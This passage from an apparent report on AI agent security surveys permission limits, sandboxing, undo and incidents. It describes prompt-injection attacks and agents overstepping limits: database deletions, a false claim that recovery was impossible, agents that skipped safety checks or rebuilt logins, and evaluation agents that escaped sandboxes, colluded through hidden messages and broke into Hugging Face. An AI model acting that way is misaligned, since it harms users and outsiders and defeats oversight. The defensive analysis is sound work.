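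Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and compared the system with an agent that holds all 15 permissions. Limits based on the department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the task prediction raised this to 84.4%, so most of the reduction came from the task prediction.

But 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could be from about 16% to 32%. The 84.4% also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for real deployment should remove a needed permission from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the accuracy of the permissions granted) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. At its standard setting, a larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed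 permission from only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unneeded one to 42%, while the small model did so for 23%.

Some of the error came from permissions that were too broad. `database_read` alone accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess, because it covers both harmless and highly sensitive records. A better predictor can't separate the two when one permission covers both. GitHub's `repo` scope has the same problem, so services would have to offer finer permissions before agents could use them.

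### Rules that change during the task

Predicting permissions at the start fails when the agent can't know what a task requires until the task is under way. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. At first, the agent needs only to find that email. The email contains instructions to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent then needs three more tools.

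Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A conventional program, called an SMT solver, then compares the calls that the old and new rules would permit. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls allowed under policy *P*, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

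*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The system can narrow the rules without approval but can't widen them. For instance, once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the system can immediately limit messages to that name. If a recent message contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't follow it unless someone approves permission to send email.

In the May 2026 version of the paper, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents performed users' tasks about as well with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

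For these results, the researchers assumed a careless user who accepted every request to widen the rules, so the approval step stopped nothing. The low attack rates came from the model writing sensible rules and the software enforcing them. The initial rules alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. A careful approver could do better, but the testers' behavior in Anthropic's experiment suggests that many people would not be careful. Progent also needs one extra model call to write the first rules and up to two after each tool call. It can't stop an attack that stays within the task's own permissions, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

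### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, prevents outside text from affecting the agent's plan. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A separate, quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.

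Separating the models isn't enough by itself. If the plan is to email a report to the address in a document, an attacker can change the address without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL handles this. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks these records and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could block sending a private file to an address from an untrusted page.

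According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. According to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL lowers the task completion rate by several percentage points and has a 2.8-fold token overhead, which makes each task considerably more expensive.

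CaMeL also limits the kinds of tasks an agent can do. A plan written before the agent opens Alice's email can't include steps that only the email reveals. Progent can add them with approval, but this is safe only if the approver is trustworthy. Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, which need tools with clear meanings, such as "send email" or "delete file".

### Browser agents

A browser agent's tools, such as clicking, scrolling and typing, don't have fixed meanings. A click at the same point on the screen could open an email or delete one. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, prevented an agent from going directly to a website, it searched for the site and clicked on the result.

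Their system instead checks the requests the browser sends to a website's server. A purchase on Amazon, for instance, produces a recognizable request no matter how the agent reached the button. For each site, someone writes an "agent sitemap" that translates these requests into actions such as "view cart" and "place order", along with policies that allow or limit those actions. A language model chooses the policies that fit the user's task, and the user confirms them.

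In the March 2026 version, models chose and filled in the right policies more than 94% of the time, and the system blocked the prompt injections in the WASP test. It added 7.25% to 15% to the time taken. The main drawback is the work of writing the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries, and someone has to update it when the site changes. They expect website developers to do this work, just as developers already do for other security settings. The browser falls back to its usual behavior for anything missing from the sitemap.

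The user also has to be specific. The system accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but rejects "purchase a coffee maker", because the second request doesn't specify which sites the agent may use. People often give agents vague requests so that they don't have to make those choices themselves.

Even a well-chosen policy can allow too much in total. An agent that may check out any cart under $50 could buy two carts at $49 each, so Meng and colleagues added an optional counter. Surapani and colleagues call limits on accumulated actions one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

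### Putting a price on authority

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system in which the agent pays for extra authority while it holds it. They call this elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of free permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. It pays from a budget that refills over time, and borrowed permissions expire. The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h* × *w*

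where *w* is the power of each borrowed permission (for example, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), *h* rises with repeated requests, and *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, private data and a way to send information out or change something outside. The multiplier *s* is 1.5 if the agent has had one of these and 3 if it has had two. The system refuses the third at any price.

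Suppose an agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input. Borrowing permission to read the project's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write to the public repository gives the agent a way to send information out, which raises the total to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In the paper's example, an agent uses 93 units if it reads the code first, asks for write access once it has found the fault, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. If it had borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240.

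These figures come from a short simulation with invented settings, and nobody has yet tested the system on real work. The experiment with privilege labels suggests that agents would respond only partly to visible prices, so the system would have to rely mainly on its enforced limits. Those limits would also block some legitimate tasks. For example, an agent that has read untrusted issues and private code can't publish anything for the rest of the session, even if the user wants it to move some private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

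The table compares the four systems that researchers have tested. The benefits aren't directly comparable, because each test measured something different.

| System | What sets the limits | Benefit in tests | Cost in tests | What people must write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-scoped credentials | A model that reads the task, plus role limits | 84.4% of weighted exposure removed | 23% of tasks lack a needed permission | Permission list, role limits, labeled tasks |
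| Progent | A model that writes rules, with approval to widen them | AgentDojo attacks fall from 39.9% to 1.0% | Approval for 6% of updates, extra model calls | Optional fixed rules |
| CaMeL | A plan made before reading outside data, plus policies | Nearly all AgentDojo attacks stopped | Several points fewer tasks completed, 2.8-fold token overhead | Policy functions |
| ceLLMate | A model that selects policies, with user confirmation | WASP attacks blocked | 7.25–15% more time, vague requests refused | A sitemap and policies for each site |

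Three of these systems use a language model to choose the limits, so their containment depends partly on the kind of judgment it was meant to replace. This is still safer than having a model judge every action. ceLLMate's model receives only the user's request and the site's prepared policies, and Progent's model writes its first rules before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. Software then enforces those limits however the agent behaves. The protection is weaker if an attacker can influence the task description, because the predictor would then grant too many permissions, as Noyan acknowledges.

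### Coding agents in a locked-down environment

A builder can also apply one strict policy to every task instead of predicting what each one needs. In August 2026, Davidovich and colleagues at Accomplish AI tested how such restrictions affect agents' work. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts per task under each of three policies. The open policy gave agents full administrator rights, a writable filesystem and unrestricted internet access. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest policy also made most of the filesystem read-only and limited the network to a fixed list of 205 domains plus the agent's own provider.

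Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost, but its success rate fell by 18 percentage points.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy because they required something it forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Success had already fallen to 66.9% in the middle setting, so restricting the network and filesystem and locking privileges more tightly lowered it by only another 1.8 points.

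Most of the losses came from 32 tasks where the benchmark's own sample solution no longer worked under the strictest policy and the researchers had to find another that complied. Success on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, where the sample solution still worked, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. A team could therefore find most of the problems with a proposed policy by checking its usual procedures against it before applying it to an agent.

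When the policy blocked agents, they usually tried another route, such as building a tool from source code when they couldn't download it, and often ran out of time. Nobody had told them about the restrictions, so they discovered each one through an error. The researchers also deliberately left out 21 domains that the sample solutions used. A company would probably describe its rules to the agent and add the sites its own projects need, so its losses could be smaller.

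The benchmark measures the drawbacks of a strict policy but not its security benefits. The policy wasn't full least privilege, because it was the same for every task and let agents read files anywhere. The benchmark also didn't test credentials for outside accounts such as GitHub.

### Whether least privilege is feasible for agents

Nobody can write an exact list of permissions in advance for a task like the one in Alice's email. If least privilege requires such a list, it's infeasible for a general agent. But a system can approximate the principle by starting with few permissions and adding more when the work requires them.

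Agents in the locked-down environment still solved nearly two-thirds of the tasks that were possible there, so the results don't support the stronger claim that restricted agents can't do useful work. The evidence on credentials is less encouraging, because Noyan's system left 23% of tasks without something they needed. An agent that runs overnight with nobody to ask could fail nearly a quarter of its tasks for this reason. A developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would have to make an extra grant for about five of them, which is inconvenient, but much less so than approving every command.

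The argument from changing tasks also doesn't apply to agents whose tasks stay the same. A company might use an agent every night to label new issues in one repository. The agent's purpose is as fixed as an Android app's, and a token with permission to read and label issues in that repository would be enough. The builder can even check permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time from a coding agent's sandbox and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the agent didn't need that permission.

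This method has been used to find malicious instructions in the rules files that coding agents read. It caught all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless files, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. It requires good tests for the task, which many software projects have but most office work lacks. It also covers only the task tested, so it is better suited to an agent that repeats the same job than to one that gets a new job every hour.

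## What isolation and undo cost in practice

A builder who has decided what an agent may reach still has to build the boundary and keep it working. Engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft who have described doing this usually had more trouble with failed starts, differences between operating systems, and tools that needed something outside the boundary than with speed. Undo can make some mistakes less serious. It works well for local files but poorly for messages, payments and other people's systems.

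### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork has the heaviest isolation of Anthropic's three agent products. It runs its code in a virtual machine, using Apple's built-in virtualization on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. Anthropic says that Cowork needs a full boot, claude.ai needs to start a container, and Claude Code's sandbox adds very little delay, but it gives no times.

Failed starts caused more trouble than slow ones and led Anthropic to move the agent loop out of the virtual machine while leaving the agent's code inside. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms are outside its kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control of the system inside.

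The isolation that protects a company from Cowork also makes the agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears in these tools as a single process, and they can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

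Anthropic had to strengthen Cowork's network boundary after an outside researcher reported a leak. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's API, which also accepts file uploads. A planted file contained instructions and an attacker's API key, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's session token. The check had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

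| Problem | Anthropic's change | Protection that remained | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed start disabled Cowork | Moved the agent loop to the user's computer | The virtual machine still limits the agent's code | Security depends partly on software outside |
| Local connectors broke, were hard to audit or needed local programs | Moved them to the user's computer | Administrators choose which to allow | Connectors run outside the boundary |
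| EDR tools couldn't see inside | Added log exports | The boundary is unchanged | No live monitoring |
| An approved domain accepted uploads to any account | Added a proxy that checks the session token | The list of approved domains still applies | Another custom part to maintain |

Anthropic concludes that builders should be wary of custom components, because the proxy it built failed while the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and other widely used components did not.

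### Differences between operating systems

A sandbox that works on one operating system may need rebuilding for another. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on Full Access and give up oversight.

According to Vaughan (2026), OpenAI considered three Windows isolation mechanisms and rejected them all. One was AppContainer, which isolates programs strongly but is meant for standalone applications, whereas a coding agent has to work with the developer's own files and tools. OpenAI instead built a sandbox from Windows user identities, file permissions and restricted access tokens.

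OpenAI later redesigned the Codex sandbox for Windows. InfoQ (2026) reports that setup now creates separate Windows accounts to run the agent's commands, and that firewall rules can control those accounts' network access. OpenAI also keeps a fallback that runs commands with a restricted version of the user's own token. So for a time, Codex users on Windows lacked containment because it was hard to build, even though OpenAI favored sandboxing on other systems.

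Users also run into trouble where a sandbox exists. In thread titles from April and May 2026 on the Cursor Community Forum, users reported a sandbox that wouldn't run in a development container unless they disabled security options, and a command that waited for approval before creating a second working copy of a project. In another thread, the sandbox blocked a connection to Docker, the program that runs containers. These posts don't show how common the problems are.

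The Docker case is hard to fix with better configuration. A program that controls Docker can often start a container with access to files outside the sandbox. Allowing the agent to connect to Docker may therefore let it escape the sandbox, but blocking the connection prevents it from doing work that involves containers.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In August 2026, after a year in production, two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, published *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*. They argue for moving control out of the model and into the software that runs it. *Hitzefrei for On-Call* (Reimling, 2026) dates the product's general release to March 2026, so the agent was in preview for more than half of that year.

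The engineers describe four failures, none caused by an attacker. In the original design, the harness, the agent's code and its credentials shared one machine. When its GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk. In another case, the agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free online text-recognition service.

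Microsoft responded by splitting the system in two. The agent loop and the rules now run in a trusted environment, while the agent's code and tools run in a separate microVM. The agent can install packages and start programs there, but it can't read or change the harness, and it can reach only approved network destinations. Microsoft chose microVMs because containers share the host's kernel.

Tools inside the microVM still have to log in to outside services. Microsoft gives them a placeholder instead of a real credential. When a tool sends a request, a proxy outside the microVM checks the request and replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a placeholder for pushing code to one branch can't be used to change the repository's settings. This limits credentials far more tightly than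 the local coding agents do by default.

But secrets can also appear in the data an agent reads. During one investigation, the agent found a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in its long-term memory, with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

The fourth failure was an action the agent had permission to take. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead with the shutdown because the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe. Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. It is also building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes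 proceed, based on the operation, the target and the evidence. Microsoft compares this approach to Claude Code's auto mode.

Finally, before the agent starts reasoning, the requester's role determines which tools, memory and credentials it can use. A team shares the agent, so without this step a junior user could get it to use an administrator's access, which is the confused deputy problem again.

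Microsoft presents cases but no speed measurements or failure rates from before and after the change. The cases support some parts of its argument better than others. The closed network would stop the screenshot upload, and the proxy would keep the agent from storing a usable GitHub token. Protection in the copied-secret case depends on a filter that is still in testing, and in the shutdown case it depends on a person's judgment. Microsoft also found that an agent could use one tool to take an action blocked in another, and that a connected MCP server could expand what it offered after approval. It says it has closed both gaps.

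Customers may also get less containment than this design suggests. Microsoft's network documentation from mid-2026 lists unrestricted access as the default and recommends a private virtual network for production. Microsoft's guide to repairs describes an Autonomous mode for patterns the customer trusts, which conflicts with the rule that a person approves every change. The documentation may describe a different version from the one in the engineers' account.

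### Rollback, staging and compensation

Undo can cover some mistakes that isolation allows. Rollback returns a system to a saved state, as version control does for code and snapshots do for disks. Staging holds an action until someone approves it, for example by leaving an email as a draft or a code change on its own branch. Compensation offsets an action's effect with another action, such as a refund or a correction.

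Emails, leaked secrets and payments resist all three:

| Action | Rollback | Staging | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | The recipient still has a copy | Helps only before sending | A correction can't make the recipient forget |
| Leaked password | Other people's copies remain | Works only if someone notices the secret first | A new password stops later use but not earlier misuse |
| Payment | The payer can't rewrite the bank's records | Gives time to cancel | A refund may need the recipient's cooperation |

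Staging is the most useful safeguard for these actions because it works before the harm occurs. But the agent can't finish its task until the email goes out, and then the user depends on whoever, or whatever, approved it.

### What version control can restore

Coding agents already rely heavily on version control, so auto mode skips review of most edits inside a project. This works well for changes to files the user has committed (saved in the project's history).

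Uncommitted work is easier to lose. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well Git, the most common version control system, undoes the changes made by failed agent sessions. They replayed five such sessions in 15 trials, restored the project each time and checked whether work could continue. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and work could not continue in any trial. Adding a command that deletes untracked files fixed 12 of the 15, but that command also deletes any new files the user hasn't yet added to Git. The other three trials involved file permissions that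 Git doesn't record.

A Git reset also doesn't affect running programs, which may still be working from files that no longer exist. Databases are usually outside Git too, and a shared one is particularly hard to restore because colleagues keep changing it. Returning it to yesterday's backup removes their work since then along with the agent's mistake.

Hapuarachchi collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products and frameworks. Users recovered the agent's work fully in 19 cases, partially in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback fully recovered the work in only 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in 1 of 27. Most of the evidence comes from GitHub issues, which people usually file when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't measure how often recovery fails. They do show that an undo command doesn't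 ensure that a user can recover.

None of the 38 offered a way to counteract an agent's effects on outside systems. Two could clean up after their own failed steps, but not after what the agent had done elsewhere.

### Research on undo for agents

Researchers proposed undo as an alternative to approval prompts well before these products were common. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people can judge a result more easily than a proposed command. It proposed running the action, showing the user what happened and letting them keep or reverse it.

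GoEX could reverse an action in two ways. It could restore a saved version, using Git for files and transactions for databases, or run an opposite action written by a language model. For files and databases, it tested the model's reversal together with the original action in a container. Saved versions gave stronger guarantees but used more resources, and holding a database transaction open could make other users wait. GoEX still relied on limiting the agent's access for actions with no reliable undo, such as sending email.

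Later systems made saving and restoring much faster. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that each step of a coding agent's work changed about 12% of its programs' memory and only 0.005% of its files. Their system, DeltaBox, saves only those changes while the agent waits for the model's next response.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) extended undo to remote databases. Before a supported change, its proxy saves the rows the change will affect so that it can restore them later. It rejects requests it can't reverse. The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which rules out many shared databases.

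Cordon uses staging, which keeps file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outside effects until Cordon has checked the whole task. It can then detect, for example, that a harmless-looking message summarizes a file containing a password. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of failure Cordon addresses, the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

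The overheads in the table come from different tests, so only the paired rows are directly comparable.

| System | What it can restore | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planarian | Files, programs and supported database changes | 1–3% more time |
| Full container snapshots, in Planarian's tests | Files and programs | 20–59% more time |
| DeltaBox | Files and programs | 11 milliseconds to save, 2 to restore |
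| E2B, an existing sandbox, in DeltaBox's tests | Files and programs | 1,072 milliseconds to save, 425 to restore |
| Cordon, with a person approving each risky task | Local files, with outside effects held back | 23% more time |

Most of Cordon's added time comes from waiting for approval. When it rejected risky tasks instead, average time fell by 7.5%, because the agent stopped sooner.

### The irreversibility budget

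An action that is acceptable from one agent can also be harmful when many agents take it. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure to loss in a day. If a price alert leads all the agents to buy at once, every order can pass its own check while the total far exceeds the daily limit.

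Their proposal is a shared budget for losses that remain after refunds and other recovery. Software outside the agents estimates this remaining loss, *c*, before each action. It allows the action only if

*E* + *c* ≤ *B*

where *E* is the exposure already reserved or spent and *B* is the budget. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. In the simulation, the company eventually recovers an average of 75% of a purchase, but the system charges 52% of the price to the budget to allow for a bad outcome. A $50,000 order therefore uses $26,000. Nine such orders use $234,000, and the system refuses a tenth.

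Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. With only individual limits, the 50 agents' losses exceeded the company's tolerance every time, by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. In every run with correct prices, the shared budget kept losses within the company's tolerance, and they averaged about half of it.

The budget also blocked useful work. It allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during the rush. Once the agents had used it up, routine orders had to wait until it refilled or someone approved an exception.

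The method depends on correctly estimating the loss each action could cause. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Losses exceeded it in 59% of runs when the event that triggered the purchases also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The accounting took only 2.6 microseconds per action in a test on one computer, so the hard part is estimating the loss. That would be much harder for a leaked medical record than for an order for supplies. No company has yet tested the system with real purchases.

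### Which costs can fall

Saving and restoring an agent's work is already getting faster. An overhead of 1–3% is too small to explain why a builder would leave out isolation or undo. The engineering work is a better explanation, because someone has to support each operating system, connect existing tools and respond when the isolation boundary breaks something.

Platform companies are starting to take over some of this work. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) describes a toolkit, generally available since October 7, 2026, that lets developers state which files, networks and processes an agent may use, with the platform enforcing those limits. Buligini and Kalis's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes (Preview)* describes a product that gives other builders the sandbox service Azure SRE Agent uses. Willison has helped release three sandbox servers for agents that run outside the sandbox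 but execute their code inside it, much as Cowork now does. A small team using parts like these could avoid building its own Windows sandbox or credential boundary, though it would still have to check what each part covers.

Shared components could also improve security, because many more people test a widely used hypervisor than one company's custom proxy. Better support from security vendors might restore some of the monitoring that Cowork's virtual machine blocks. But builders who use a ready-made sandbox must still decide whether an agent should control Docker and which database it needs, and each exception gives the agent a way to affect something outside the sandbox.

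Whether an agent's action in an outside service can be undone depends on the company that runs the service. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that can be reversed exactly, actions that can only be offset, and actions that can't be offset at all. It argues that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, although a better model may take fewer actions that need undoing. To make undoing easier, services have to change their tools, for example by adding a cancellation period or a way to reverse a request. Some databases already let an agent work on a separate branch and merge the changes later. An email service could hold each of an agent's messages for an hour before sending it, but some would then arrive too late to be useful.

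## What incident reports show

Coding agents deleted live databases in July 2025 and April 2026. Both agents had been given written instructions meant to prevent this, but they had enough access to do it anyway. In the most serious incidents of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems while the companies were testing the models' hacking skills. The test environments should have had no internet connection, and many of the usual guardrails were switched off. The public record therefore includes failures of both guardrails and containment, each with little of the other as backup, but it doesn't show how often either kind of safeguard works.

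### Deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using an agent to build an app on Replit, a platform for making and running software. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Replit could have enforced the freeze outside the model by making the live database read-only until Lemkin lifted the freeze.

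Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he apparently believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. Replit's later fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. If the agent had been working on a separate development database, its mistake would have destroyed only test data.

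The second deletion happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent the request. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared from view at the same time.

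One of the agent's written rules forbade destructive Git commands unless the user had explicitly asked for them. Deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a Git command, but Crane treated the deletion as a violation, and so did the agent when Crane questioned it. The rule's purpose clearly covered the deletion even though its wording didn't, so the rule could have prevented it only if the model had recognized before acting that the rule applied.

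Crane had created the key for a different task, adding and removing web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Giving the agent its own login with limited permissions would not have been enough, because the agent could still read a file containing this much more powerful key. Most local coding agents' sandboxes also let the agent read files containing keys by default.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token with narrower access was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. He conceded that the token creation steps didn't make this choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

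Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a key works but not which operations it permits. If PocketOS had needed to manage domains for its live service, a token limited to that service might still have been able to delete its storage. Railway offers finer permissions to outside applications that connect through OAuth, but Crane's key was an ordinary token.

A delay before deletion would have protected the data even with the broad key. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but its API deleted them immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer asked in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) about recovering a volume, and a Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay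 protects customers from mistakes by agents, scripts and people, and Railway doesn't need to identify which of them sent the request.

Railway recovered the PocketOS data, and Crane announced the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware. But on the Saturday in between, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

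### The AWS outage

The third accident is less certain because Amazon disputes the press account. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that one system at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

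Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false.

Amazon's explanation omits what Kiro did, but it is compatible with the newspaper's account. An agent could have chosen a destructive plan and been able to carry it out because its role had too much access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the agents reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review their changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

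Amazon also argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or through a manual action. The access problem does exist in those cases too, but an agent, unlike an ordinary script, can generate the step that deletes an environment without anyone having written it. A company that lets agents use its existing roles therefore has more reason to check what those roles permit.

### Data sent to outsiders

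In Invariant Labs' GitHub connector demonstration of May 2025, described earlier, the agent could leak private files because it had access to all of its owner's repositories, not just the public one. Checking the connector for malware wouldn't have helped, because a connector can be sound software and still bring an attacker's text into the agent's input. Anthropic's engineers make this point about GitHub connectors in general.

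In February 2026, during an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with instructions to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of those runs.

This was a single prompt, so the result doesn't mean that 96% of such attacks would work. It does illustrate the weakness, mentioned earlier, of guardrails that compare an action with the user's wishes. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Its engineers concluded that only limits on the environment work here, namely a network rule that blocks the upload and a file rule that keeps the keys out of reach.

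That conclusion now looks slightly too strong, because a rule later added to auto mode forbids sending secrets out, even at the user's request, and gives the classifier a basis for stopping this attack. Unlike a closed network, the classifier still has to recognize that the data is secret, which is harder when the prompt tells the agent to encode it first.

In the Claude Cowork leak described earlier, a planted file got the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The model followed the planted instructions, so its training failed first. The network filter was working, but it let the upload through because the address was on the approved list.

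The GitHub token, the PocketOS key and Cowork's approved address each gave access to a whole account or service when the task needed only a few operations there. Some containment existed in all three cases, but it was too coarse to block the harmful request without also blocking the useful ones.

Containment can also fail because of ordinary bugs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code in a project folder running on a developer's machine before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. The model made no decision in these cases, so better training couldn't have prevented them. Crane cites another example from December 2025, in which a Cursor agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running after the user told it not to run anything. A Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything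 until the user approves.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to find and use flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes that had no internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had tested this setup, but the agents used previously unknown flaws to get out through that service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data.

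The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they left messages in the package service and shared access and discoveries. Some agents found the messages and refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". Other agents carried on, so these refusals didn't protect Hugging Face.

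This is the clearest case of a capable agent defeating containment that its developer had built and checked. It is also the best evidence in these incidents for behavioral guardrails. The evaluation ran without the system prompt, harness, classifiers and reviewing model that OpenAI's customers get. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

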